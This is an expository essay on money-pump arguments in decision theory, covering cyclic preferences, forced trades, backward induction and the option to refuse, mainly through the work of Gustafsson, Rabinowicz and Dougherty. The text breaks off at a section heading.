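# Forced trades and the option to decline in money-pump arguments

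## Preferences, holdings and the standard money pump

Decision theory studies which choices are rational, given what an agent wants and believes. Within it, money-pump arguments are used to argue that certain patterns of preferences are irrational. Such an argument describes a series of offers and tries to show that an agent with the pattern would go along with them and end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists have used these arguments mostly to defend expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks its options by their average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends three of the theory's four basic axioms this way, and the fourth with what he concedes is only almost a money pump.

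In the usual money-pump stories, the agent can decline any offer and keep its holding, which is whatever it has before the offer comes. Whether this freedom defeats the argument is an old question.

### Mr. S. and the three professorships

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., to whom a "cynical department head" offers a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra standing outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in pay is enough to outweigh rank. Each comparison looks sensible on its own, but the three preferences form a cycle.

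The department head knows Mr. S.'s preferences. Since Mr. S. prefers B to C, the department head offers him B, the associate professorship, for a small consideration, and Mr. S. pays $25. He then pays another $25 for A, the full professorship. As Mr. S. is leaving, the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr. S. would rather have C than A. He says he could arrange that too, but the story ends before he names his condition. Davidson and colleagues credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration for the story. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips published ten years later.

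Describing the story as a series of trades requires saying what Mr. S. holds at the start, which the 1955 text leaves implicit. The natural reading is that C is his if he pays nothing. He then pays $25 to trade C for B and another $25 to trade B for A. At this point he has lost out by his own standards, since he prefers C to A, but he has not yet paid for something he already had. A third payment would return him to C, poorer by $50 plus the price of the last trade. Only this third trade would make it exploitation in the sense that matters for the argument, which is knowingly ending with a worse version of what one could have kept by refusing every offer. In Gustafsson's retelling, the starting holding is explicit. A dean gives a candidate contract A, takes three bribes of $20, and returns contract A to the candidate, who is now $60 poorer.

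The 1955 authors may not have been trying to show exploitation. Their main complaint is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and whichever job he picks, he prefers another. They add the bribes afterwards to make the point vivid. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads them this way and adds that Mr. S.'s choices would be irrational whether or not he let himself be pumped. Gustafsson also doubts that they meant to show him paying for what he could have kept. The founding example therefore depends rather little on the trades, but later versions depend on them almost entirely, which is why the option to refuse became so important for those versions.

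### Kinds of preference

Decision theorists usually start with one relation, "at least as preferred as" (written ≿), and define the others in terms of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definitions of the first two below, and Gustafsson adds the third.

- Strict preference (X ≻ Y): X is at least as preferred as Y, but the reverse doesn't hold. This is how Mr. S. stands towards A and B, and it is what plain "prefers" means.
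- Indifference (X ∼ Y): each is at least as preferred as the other. Most people are indifferent between two identical tins of soup.
- Preferential gap (X ∥ Y): neither is at least as preferred as the other.

Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. They differ in how the agent responds to a souring. A souring of A, written A−, is an option just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as costing a dollar more. Suppose someone prefers neither an apple nor an orange, and we then charge her ten cents for the apple. If she was indifferent, she now prefers the orange. If she has a gap, she may still have no preference between the ten-cent apple and the orange, even though she prefers the free apple to the ten-cent apple.

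Gustafsson stipulates this, so a pair of options counts as a case of indifference if even the slightest souring of one would make the agent prefer the other. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. So someone who has not yet compared two flats may have no gap between them. She has a gap if comparing them would still leave neither ranked at least as high as the other.

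An agent's preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one gap. Davidson and colleagues excluded incomplete preferences with an axiom requiring that, for any two alternatives in a ranking, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or regards them as equal. They wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and replied that the axiom need only cover sets of things that one can compare.

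Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Even a careful person can have them. Gustafsson's example is coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. A drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same to him, he prefers the one with less sugar. He therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three because he has a sweet tooth. Majority voting can also produce cycles. Suppose a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A committed democrat who adopts the majority's view on every pair therefore has cyclic preferences.

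Davidson and colleagues treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and a single choice as only evidence of it. This is their answer to the objection that Mr. S. never has all three preferences at once, since he makes his comparisons at different times and his ranking may be orderly at each moment. If it turned out that Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, they would reconsider the verdict. In money pumps generally, too, the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last.

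### Why a preference comes with a price

The department head's scheme works only if Mr. S. will pay. Could he not prefer B to C and yet refuse to part with a cent to get it? Gustafsson closes this exit with a principle he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference:

If X ≻ Y, then there is a souring X− of X such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y.

The idea is that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so a small enough payment won't reverse the preference. This is plausible for Mr. S., who would already give up $500 a year in salary to be an associate rather than an assistant professor. It would be odd if a single extra payment of $25 changed his mind.

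The loss in a money pump can be anything the agent cares about, not just money. If an agent does not mind losing money, getting it to hand some over proves nothing about its rationality.

Indivisible costs pose a difficulty. An agent might care only about whole coins and prefer X to Y by exactly one coin, which leaves no smaller cost to impose. Gustafsson's solution is to impose a chance of losing a coin instead of a certain loss. The agent gets a lottery between X and X−, with the probability of X− low enough that the agent still prefers the lottery to Y. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

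Another possible problem is lexicographic preferences, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains, give one good absolute priority over another. An agent who ranks health above money in this way will not give up any health for a better car, but it will give up money, and the principle requires only one currency that works. If the exploiter can choose the currency, it is hard to see how an agent could strictly prefer one thing to another and yet be unwilling to give up anything to get it.

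### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face, in order. Each square is a choice node, a point at which the agent has to decide. The lines leaving it are the options, and each leads either to a further node or to a final result. In Gustafsson's trees the agent goes up to accept a trade and down to turn it down. The tree for what he calls the Standard Money Pump has three nodes, and its content fits in a table:

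| Node | Holding | Offer | If the agent refuses | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | it ends with A | it goes to node 2 with C |
| 2 | C | B | it ends with C | it goes to node 3 with B |
| 3 | B | A− | it ends with B | it ends with A− |

Refusing a trade at any node ends the trading, and an agent that refuses at node 1 keeps A and pays nothing. The agent's reasoning determines which of the four endings it reaches.

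Under myopic choice, the agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A myopic theatregoer buys a cheap ticket because she would rather see the play than not, without considering what she will then pay to park.

An agent using backward induction predicts what it would choose at the last node, uses that prediction to work out its choice at the node before, and so on back to the start. For example, someone who would rather eat no biscuits than a whole packet won't buy a packet if he knows he would finish it.

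Both ways of reasoning are consistent with a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, according to which what it is rational to choose at a node does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach from there. For a traveller choosing between the bus and a taxi, it makes no difference that a train left ten minutes ago. Under this principle, the agent at node 3 should consider only A− and B. It may remember that it had A for nothing at the start, but because A is now out of reach, the memory gives it no reason to turn down A−. The principle is a substantive assumption, and several proposals for rescuing the agent depend on rejecting it.

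### The pump at work

Take an agent that chooses myopically, has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and holds A. At node 1, an exploiter offers it C in exchange for A, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. At node 2, he offers B, and it accepts because it prefers B to C. At node 3, he offers A−, a soured version of A that the agent still prefers to B. Some such version exists because the agent prefers A to B. The agent accepts again and now has A back, minus a payment, though it could have kept A for free by refusing the first offer. The exploiter has the goods he started with, plus the payment.

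A money pump requires only one payment. The department head in the 1955 version charges for every exchange, but in the standard version the first two trades are free and the agent pays only for the last. The exploiter can also repeat the trades, as in Gustafsson's example, which ends with the dean, who has already collected $60, nodding towards contract C.

Yet all three trades were voluntary, and readers have long felt that the victim could just walk away. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) collects several such reactions. Schick, writing in 1986, suggested that after two trades Mr. S. may "get the drift" and refuse to trade again. McClennen thought that Mr. S. might resolve in advance to avoid any trades that would lead to exploitation. David Lewis similarly remarked that if you see the bookmaker coming, you can refuse a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together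 lose money however things turn out. Lewis did not think that refusing solved the problem, because the person still has the contradictory opinions that made the bets look attractive.

The myopic agent has a reason never to refuse, because at each node refusing would leave it with something it likes less than what it is offered. But that reason depends on considering one offer at a time. Gustafsson himself holds that a pump is convincing only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent that knows the set-up can see at node 1 that accepting every offer ends with A−, and that a single refusal would leave it with A. This raises the question of why it would not simply refuse.

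## Three meanings of "forced", and why keeping one's holding must be possible

A trade can be "forced" in three senses. The agent may have no option to refuse. It may be free to refuse, but its own preferences lead it to accept. Or it may refuse, and the exploiter repeats the offer. To test whether a loss in any of these cases counts against the agent's preferences, we can put an agent with orderly preferences in the same position. If that agent also loses, cyclic or incomplete preferences can't be the cause.

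### When keeping the holding is not an option

A closed menu is a choice that doesn't include keeping the current holding. Suppose a tenant pays $900 a month for her flat. When the lease runs out, the landlord offers her the same flat at $950, and her only alternative is a worse flat across town. She prefers her flat at $900 to her flat at $950, and prefers either to the worse flat, so she signs at $950. She ends up with a souring of what she had before, as she would after a money pump. But her preferences are complete and contain no cycle, and she made the best choice open to her. More generally, any agent with A ≻ B ≻ C that has to give up A for B or C will take B and be worse off.

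Such losses cannot count even against an agent whose preferences are cyclic, because the argument also needs what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Under this principle, if having certain preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out those preferences in every situation. The thought is that being rational should not depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the agent is to meet an exploiter. If losing from a closed menu violated a requirement of rationality, the possibility of a landlord who imposes such a loss would make it irrational for anyone to prefer a lower rent to a higher one.

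### When the agent's preferences require the trade

At the last node of the Standard Money Pump, the agent holds B and the exploiter offers A−. The agent can keep B, but it prefers A− to B and no more offers will follow, so refusing would be irrational by its own preferences. An agent with the transitive preferences A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C would refuse to swap A for C at the first node and lose nothing.

This is the sense of "forcing" in Gustafsson's definitions, which classify set-ups by what rationality says about going along with the exploiter:

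| Set-up | Condition |
|---|---|
| Forcing | At every step, rationality requires the agent to go along |
| Permitting | At every step, rationality permits the agent to go along |
| Non-prohibiting | At no step does rationality prohibit the agent from going along |
| Non-forcing | The set-up is non-prohibiting, and at some step rationality does not require the agent to go along |

Every forcing set-up is therefore permitting, and every permitting set-up is non-prohibiting.

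Gustafsson distinguishes options that are permitted from options that are merely not prohibited. On his definitions, an option is irrational only if rationality permits the agent to do otherwise and does not permit her to take that option. An option can therefore be neither permitted nor irrational, and Gustafsson thinks both options in a preferential gap are like this. Someone who is indifferent between two tins of soup is permitted to take either, but someone with a gap between an apple and an orange lacks permission to take either one, though neither choice would be irrational. It would be simpler to say that she may take either fruit, and Gustafsson concedes that his argument doesn't depend on the difference.

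Whether a pump is forcing matters a lot. Suppose the person with the gap holds the apple. An exploiter offers her the orange for it, then offers to give the apple back if she returns the orange and pays ten cents. She may accept both offers and lose ten cents. But she may also stop at the orange, and then the exploiter has only swapped an orange for an apple, which may be of no use to him. For this reason Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes, even if they are a problem for the agent.

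An agent with cyclic preferences may also face a non-forcing pump, depending on how it reasons. Under what Gustafsson calls naive choice, an agent works out which possible endings are worth choosing and sets off towards one, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. On one rule for choosing from a cycle, a naive agent in the Standard Money Pump may aim for A, B or C, but not for A−. If it aims for B, it makes two trades, then chooses A− over B. But it could just as rationally have kept A at the start. A myopic agent, by contrast, has to accept the trade at every node.

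Whether a series of offers is forcing therefore depends on the agent's preferences and on which way of reasoning is rational. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents the Upfront Money Pump, which is built for agents that look ahead. In this pump, the agent is first asked to give money away for nothing.

### When the exploiter repeats the offer

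An agent that foresees the money pump might turn down the first offer and expect no further offers. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), points out that this reply to the money-pump argument assumes that a single refusal preserves the status quo. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), had already dropped that assumption by using a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent turns down.

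Dougherty illustrates this with ice cream. Jones prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She holds a pint of vanilla, and Mr Whippee announces that he will make exactly three offers. While she has vanilla, he will offer strawberry in exchange for the vanilla and a payment of whatever size she chooses. While she has strawberry, he will offer chocolate, and while she has chocolate, he will offer vanilla. If she refuses the strawberry, he will offer it again.

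Jones can keep her vanilla by saying no three times, but saying no once doesn't guarantee that she keeps it, because she may accept a later offer. If she still has vanilla at the third offer, for example, she will want the strawberry. Someone who likes vanilla best, then strawberry, then chocolate would say no three times and keep the vanilla and all her money. Unlike a closed menu, persistence alone does no harm to an agent with orderly preferences.

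This holds only if refusing does not itself make the customer worse off. If each refusal meant ten minutes in the cold, Jones could keep her vanilla by refusing everything, but she would end up worse off, and so would the orderly customer. No one could keep the vanilla without being made worse off. A persistent seller whose visits are a nuisance therefore imposes a small closed menu on everyone he visits, whatever their preferences.

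### The Principle of Unexploitability

Gustafsson turns the charge of exploitation into a precise rule, the Principle of Unexploitability, which he calls the main assumption of money-pump arguments. It forbids an agent to follow a plan, P−, when four conditions hold:

1. The plan leads to X−, a souring of some X. Ending up with something different, such as an orange instead of an apple, is not enough.
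2. The agent prefers X to X−.
3. The agent also has an available plan, P, which leads to X, and P is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of the exploiter's offers.
4. The agent knows what decision problem it faces.

The tenant does not meet the third condition, because no plan available to her would have let her keep her flat at $900. Under the principle, then, paying $950 does not count against her.

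The same condition also excludes some cases in which the agent does have a better plan. In what Gustafsson calls the Three-Way Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences first chooses among three branches. Whichever it picks, it ends up paying for A, B or C when another branch would have given it the same thing for free. But if the agent started with A and ends with C− (C minus the payment), it has not paid for something it could have kept, because it never had C. It may even prefer C− to A, in which case it is better off by its own standards, and the exploiter had to give up C to get the money. Gustafsson concludes that the scheme doesn't work as exploitation.

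For a plan to be available on Gustafsson's account, the agent must be able to follow it intentionally, forming the intention to carry it through and then acting accordingly at each node it reaches. He stipulates that all plans in the set-ups he discusses are available in this sense. One objection is that this requirement is too weak. At the first offer, Jones can form a plan to refuse three times, but she can't make her later self carry it out, so perhaps keeping the vanilla was never really open to her.

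Gustafsson replies to this objection in discussing the Upfront Money Pump. He says that the first choice may well be rational, given the agent's preferences, but that the argument is aimed at the preferences themselves. The agent can't ensure that it will keep its holding, because its preferences are cyclic. The comparison with the tenant supports him. Her landlord prevents her from keeping the old rent, whereas only Jones's own later choices prevent her from keeping her vanilla. But the reply assumes that a rational Jones must act at each offer on her preference between the options still open. Someone who thinks she could rationally stick to an earlier resolution would blame her lack of resolve rather than her preferences.

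### Missing out on a gain

An agent can also do badly without paying for something it already had. Suppose Mr. S. holds the full professorship (A). The department head will let him swap it for the associate post (B), then that for the assistant post (C), and then that for the full professorship with an extra $10 a year (A+). If he refuses any swap, the offers stop. Mr. S. prefers the assistant post to a full professorship with only $10 more, and his full preferences are A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A+.

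If he reasons backwards, he predicts that he would refuse the last swap and stay with C. He would therefore refuse the second swap, since he prefers B to C, and so he refuses the first, since he prefers A to B. He keeps A, although accepting all three swaps would have given him A+.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a case with this structure, from an earlier paper by Rabinowicz. They grant that forgoing a sure benefit may be problematic, but deny that it makes the agent vulnerable to exploitation. Mr. S. still has what he started with, and the department head has gained nothing from him.

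Yet his failure looks a lot like exploitation, since in both cases the agent ends up with something when it could have had the same thing plus some money. Hammond's principle of Normal-Form Consequentialism would treat the two cases alike. It requires an agent to follow only plans whose results it would pick in a direct choice among the results of all its available plans. Gustafsson notes that his own principle is weaker, and his reason for not adopting the stronger one is a case with infinitely many offers.

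### The Infinite Money Pump

Suppose an agent holds A and prefers more money to less, so that … ≻ A++ ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ A−. An exploiter offers to swap A for A+, which is A with an extra dollar, then A+ for A++, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. But if it accepts every offer, it has to return all the money it gained and pay a dollar of its own, which leaves it with A−.

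Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent who accepts them all ends up paying for something they could have kept. If this agent has to accept every offer, money-pump arguments prove too much, because they would imply that a preference is irrational when no one thinks it is.

Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. Suppose it did. At the first node, the agent would predict that it will accept all the later offers. Accepting the first offer would then lead to A−, while refusing would leave it with A. The agent prefers A, so accepting would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

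He uses a similar argument to show that rationality can't even permit the agent to accept every offer. This argument needs an extra rule that it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could lead to A−, which is worse than the A the agent gets by refusing.

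Gustafsson argues against the rule that an agent should always stop at the first way out of a series like this. He adds an opening offer in which the exploiter agrees to go away for a small payment, less than the penalty for accepting everything. An agent that followed the rule would then pay for A when it could have kept A for free.

His own answer, which he presents only as a sketch, is that the agent should act on a rationale it would still find compelling later. One such rationale is "Don't pay for what you can keep", which would have the agent walk away with A. "Stop after a million dollars" would not stay compelling, because on reaching a million the agent would see nothing special about that number and would want to go on. Gustafsson also considers having the agent stop at random, with a small chance at each offer. This would guarantee that it stops eventually if it abides by the random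 result, but it would be tempted to draw again.

Whether or not this sketch works, the agent can't avoid forgoing a sure benefit. If it keeps A, it could have had A+. If it stops with a million dollars, it could have had a million and one, and if it never stops, it does worse than if it had refused everything. The same can happen in a single choice, such as when someone may name any whole number of dollars and receive it. In all these cases the agent can avoid exploitation, but it will forgo a benefit even if it prefers more money to less. Gustafsson therefore takes only exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

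### Should only exploitation count?

There is a reason to count only exploitation as losing. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, a single possible case is enough to condemn a set of preferences, so agents with good preferences should always be able to avoid losing. It seems they can always avoid exploitation, but they can't always avoid forgoing a sure benefit. The restriction also makes Gustafsson's task harder. He admits it would be much easier if every failure to take the better version counted as irrational.

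But one could also handle the infinite cases with a different restriction, which counts forgone benefits as a sign of irrationality only when the number of possible endings is finite. In a finite series of offers with certain outcomes, an agent with complete and orderly preferences can always reason backwards to reach an ending to which it prefers no other. The Infinite Money Pump has no best ending. Mr. S. had only four possible endings, so missing the extra $10 would still count as a sign of irrationality in his case.

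Gustafsson relies on something like this in his argument against incomplete preferences, which uses a principle about two-step choices called the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Suppose a man with a bus pass can swap it for a parking permit at no charge. He declines, knowing that the next and last offer will be the same permit for $5, and then buys it. He hasn't paid for anything he could have kept, since walking away would have left him with the bus pass. But he could have had the permit for free, and his pair of choices is irrational under the principle. Gustafsson notes in a footnote that the principle applies even when walking away would leave the agent with the other option. This doesn't contradict his treatment of the infinite cases, because the principle covers only two choices with a definite end. But it suggests that what the agent originally held is not all that matters.

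Adding a standard about missed gains might not settle the wider dispute about consistency. *On money pumps* (2001) defines invulnerability to money pumps and a separate requirement, "maximal opportunism", and shows that behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Two further conditions must be combined with maximal opportunism to recover choices that follow a single ordering.

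An agent that turned down every offer would keep its holding and could never be exploited, however cyclic its preferences. It might miss any number of good trades, but on Gustafsson's standard only exploitation would count against it. A forcing money pump therefore has to show that refusing would be irrational for an agent with those preferences, even when the agent can see where accepting will lead.

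## Foresight, refusal and repeated offers to an agent with cyclic preferences

In a 1986 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Schick objects that an agent with cyclic preferences may refuse to trade: "seeing what is in store for him, he may well reject the offer". This leaves open which offer the agent should reject and why rejecting it would be rational for someone who prefers what is offered, but backward induction answers both questions.

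### Solving the standard pump backwards

In the Standard Money Pump, an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A starts with A and is offered C, then B, then A−, which is A minus a payment. A single refusal ends the trading. The solution also depends on how the agent ranks C and A−. It presumably prefers C, since it already prefers C to A.

At node 3, the agent would hold B and would accept A−. At node 2, it would hold C and know that taking B would lead to A−. It prefers C to A−, so it would refuse B. At node 1, swapping A for C therefore means ending with C, which it prefers to A. So the agent accepts C, turns down B, and pays nothing.

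So the agent sees the trap but doesn't turn down the first trade. Rabinowicz also checks the odd case in which the agent prefers A− to C. It would then accept the trades at nodes 2 and 3, foresee this at node 1, and turn down the first trade because it prefers A to A−.

His general argument covers cycles of any length and any number of rounds. An agent that correctly predicts its own choices accepts the first trade only if it prefers the final result to what it holds. Otherwise it refuses, the trading stops, and it keeps its holding. McClennen had argued in 1990, and Rabinowicz in 1995, that foresight defeats the money pump. But the argument works only if one refusal is enough to keep the holding, and in the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump in which one refusal is not enough.

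### An exploiter who comes back

In this pump, the persistent exploiter makes three offers in total, including repeats of any the agent refuses. In the original version, the agent pays for every trade, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz simplify this to a single payment. The agent's holdings depend only on how many trades it has made: A after none, C after one, B after two and A− after three. The table works backwards from the last offer.

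| Offer | Holding | On offer | Final result if the agent accepts | Final result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A− | A− | B |
| Third | C | B | B | C |
| Third | A | C | C | A |
| Second | C | B | A− | B |
| Second | A | C | B | C |
| First | A | C | A− | B |

(The decision tree has seven nodes and the table six rows, because there are two ways to reach the third offer with C.)

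The agent accepts every offer. The third offer is the last, so the agent takes whichever option it prefers, which is always the trade. At the second offer, it knows that it will accept the third whatever it holds. If it has C, accepting now leads to A− and refusing leads to B, and it prefers A−. If it still has A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, and it prefers B. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so it accepts. It ends up having paid to get back the A it started with.

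An agent that refuses the first offer therefore ends up with B rather than keeping A, because it finishes one trade short. Rabinowicz proves by induction that the same thing happens with any number of options and rounds. If the agent is going to accept all the remaining offers, refusing now means it finishes one step further back in the cycle, with something it likes less. The proof assumes that one more small payment never reverses a preference, so it doesn't cover an agent that becomes more careful with money as it gets poorer.

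As with Jones's vanilla, three refusals would keep A, but the agent would not make the third.

### Trust after a mistake

To decide whether to accept the first trade, the agent has to predict what it would do if it refused. According to backward induction, refusing would be irrational. So the agent must predict how it would behave after an irrational choice, and it is unclear why the agent should expect to be rational afterwards. Binmore, Pettit and Sugden, among others, raised this objection to backward induction in the 1980s.

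Gustafsson shows how such doubts could protect the agent from the money pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first trade, it would irrationally refuse the next two and be left with C. Suppose it also expects that if it refused the first trade, it would choose rationally, swapping A for C and then C for B. Since it prefers B to C, it should refuse the first trade. Accepting that trade would therefore be irrational, so the agent predicts further irrational choices only after an irrational one. These predictions are consistent, and an agent that makes them ends up with B and pays nothing. To rule them out, we would have to require rational agents to keep trusting themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice, which seems very demanding.

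Rabinowicz had suggested that in a short pump, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss earlier lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty replies that some agents have less confidence in themselves. Reaching the third offer with the original holding also takes two irrational refusals in a row, and an agent might reasonably see this as a sign of a tendency to choose badly. (Dougherty also says that Rabinowicz made a slip in claiming that only the final node lies off the rational path. But in Rabinowicz's text this remark comes before the new pump and concerns the standard one, of which it is true.)

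### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump largely avoids this problem. The exploiter first offers A− for A, in effect asking for money in return for nothing. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

| Node | Holding | On offer | Final result if the agent accepts | Predicted result if it refuses |
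|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | A− | B |
| 2 | A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | C | A |

At node 3, the agent prefers C to A, so it would take C. At node 2, refusing B would therefore lead to C, and the agent prefers B to C, so it would take B. At node 1, refusing to pay would lead to B, and the agent prefers A− to B, so it pays.

The agent prefers A to both A− and B, so only the offer of C is attractive on its own. A myopic agent would therefore refuse twice, swap A for C and keep its money. An agent with foresight could refuse all three offers and keep A. But it knows that it would accept C at the last node, and that it would therefore take B at the second node to avoid ending up with C. It pays for A− at the first node to avoid ending up with B. An agent whose preferences were ordered A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C would refuse at all three nodes, and would know this in advance.

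Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem "BI-terminating" if, at every node, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the problem. In such problems they can defend backward induction with a weaker assumption. The agent has to stay rational, and keep trusting its own rationality, only at nodes that it can reach without having chosen irrationally. For the Upfront Money Pump, their proof goes as follows:

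1. Suppose it is rational to refuse to pay at node 1. Then an agent that reaches node 2 has no reason to doubt itself.
2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse B at node 2. Then the agent expects to choose rationally at node 3, which means taking C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B was not rational after all.
3. The agent would therefore take B at node 2. At node 1 it can foresee this, and it prefers A− to B. So refusing to pay is irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

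Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider whether paying could be irrational too, so that the agent goes wrong whatever it does at node 1. They reply that we can consistently suppose that paying is rational. For example, if the agent expects to take B after refusing, paying gets it something it prefers to B.

The same proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. Suppose that refusing the first trade is rational there. The agent would then choose well afterwards and end with B. To reach a contradiction, we would need to show that accepting leads to A−, which the agent prefers to B. But accepting might be irrational, and an agent that accepted irrationally might go on to choose badly and end with C. Gustafsson uses this possibility to show how the agent could escape the pump.

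Rabinowicz claimed in 2001 that any scheme for exploiting cyclic preferences would have to lack the BI-terminating structure. The closest he came was a case in which the agent misses a gain, as Mr. S. missed the extra $10 a year by keeping his professorship. The Upfront Money Pump reverses that case by replacing the benefit at the end with a cost at the start. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) have since produced a money pump against ambiguity aversion, roughly a preference for betting on known odds over unknown ones. Their argument also does not assume that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

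The payment can also be very large. Suppose a one-cent difference never reverses any of the agent's preferences, however much the agent is already paying. The exploiter can then prepare just over a hundred million offers. The last is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The agent is free to refuse every offer, but by backward induction it should accept the first. It is hard to imagine anyone being confident of that many predictions about their own choices. But as Schick himself pointed out, the argument doesn't need a large loss. Any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

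### The deluxe pump

Dougherty's own pump doesn't use backward induction. Jones still prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, but she now starts with a pint of each. Mr Whippee will offer her strawberry for her vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for a pint of strawberry, then vanilla for a pint of chocolate. She can refuse any trade without affecting the others. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each, but less money.

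Dougherty uses dominance reasoning to argue that Jones does better to accept each trade, whatever she does about the other two. The table shows this reasoning for the first trade.

| Her other decisions | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts both other trades | One pint of each, minus the payment | Two vanilla, one chocolate |
| She accepts only the second | One strawberry, two chocolate, minus the payment | One vanilla, two chocolate |
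| She accepts only the third | One vanilla, two strawberry, minus the payment | Two vanilla, one strawberry |
| She refuses both | Two strawberry, one chocolate, minus the payment | One pint of each |

In every row, accepting means giving up a pint of vanilla and the payment for a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry to both together. The same reasoning applies to the other trades, so she accepts all three. She doesn't have to predict her later choices, and it makes no difference whether she trusts herself. Yet if she had refused all three trades, she would have had a pint of each flavor and kept her money.

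The argument assumes that her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she already has. Dougherty admits that it fails against Smith, whose preferences over single pints are cyclic but become orderly when Smith has at least two pints. It also requires goods that an agent can hold several units of, so it could not be used on Mr. S., who can hold only one of the three professorships.

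Jones's decisions must also not influence one another. Suppose that accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them. She would then be choosing between ending up with a pint of each after paying and keeping a pint of each for free, so she should refuse. Dougherty rules this out by assuming that Jones's choices don't change her preferences and that she decides each trade solely on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that these assumptions are enough. One choice might damage her later rationality, and she might then perversely turn trades down because she prefers to accept them. This would be strange and arguably against the spirit of Dougherty's second assumption, but his argument still needs some assumption about how one choice affects the next. Dougherty thinks such an assumption is less controversial than the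 assumption that an agent's trust in itself survives its mistakes, and he presents his pump as a complement to Rabinowicz's.

### Whether the agent can secure A

Gustafsson finds in work by Sobel, Seidenfeld and Buchak the objection that Jones can't bind her later self. That objection also applies to the Upfront Money Pump. The agent can secure A− by accepting the first offer, but it can't secure A. If only the results it can secure count, the agent has taken the better of the two available, A− over B.

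Gustafsson blames the cycle for this, and we can check his reply by reversing one preference at a time with the offers unchanged. If the agent preferred A to C, it would refuse C at node 3, so it could safely refuse the two earlier offers and keep A. If it preferred B to A, it would refuse to pay and end with B. If it preferred C to B, it would refuse the first two offers and end with C. The agent pays only if it has all three preferences, so it makes sense to blame the combination.

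Hedden defends the agent by comparing its earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If rational players can do this, perhaps the selves of a rational agent can too. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences. The selves in a money pump share all their preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones chose, so they should be able to coordinate. With cyclic preferences, though, coordination may still be hard, because the selves agree about every pair of results but for each of A, B and C they all prefer one of the others.

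Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, argues that a logically competent agent can be exploited only if it makes its decisions one by one. An agent that decided on all three offers together could refuse them all. But deciding this way can be burdensome and inconvenient, especially when the opportunities are spread over time. Rabinowicz therefore concludes only that an agent had better not have cyclic preferences if it wants to be able to decide piecemeal. He gives the securability objection more weight than Gustafsson does, since on his account the loss depends partly on how the agent makes its decisions.

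### Self-regulation

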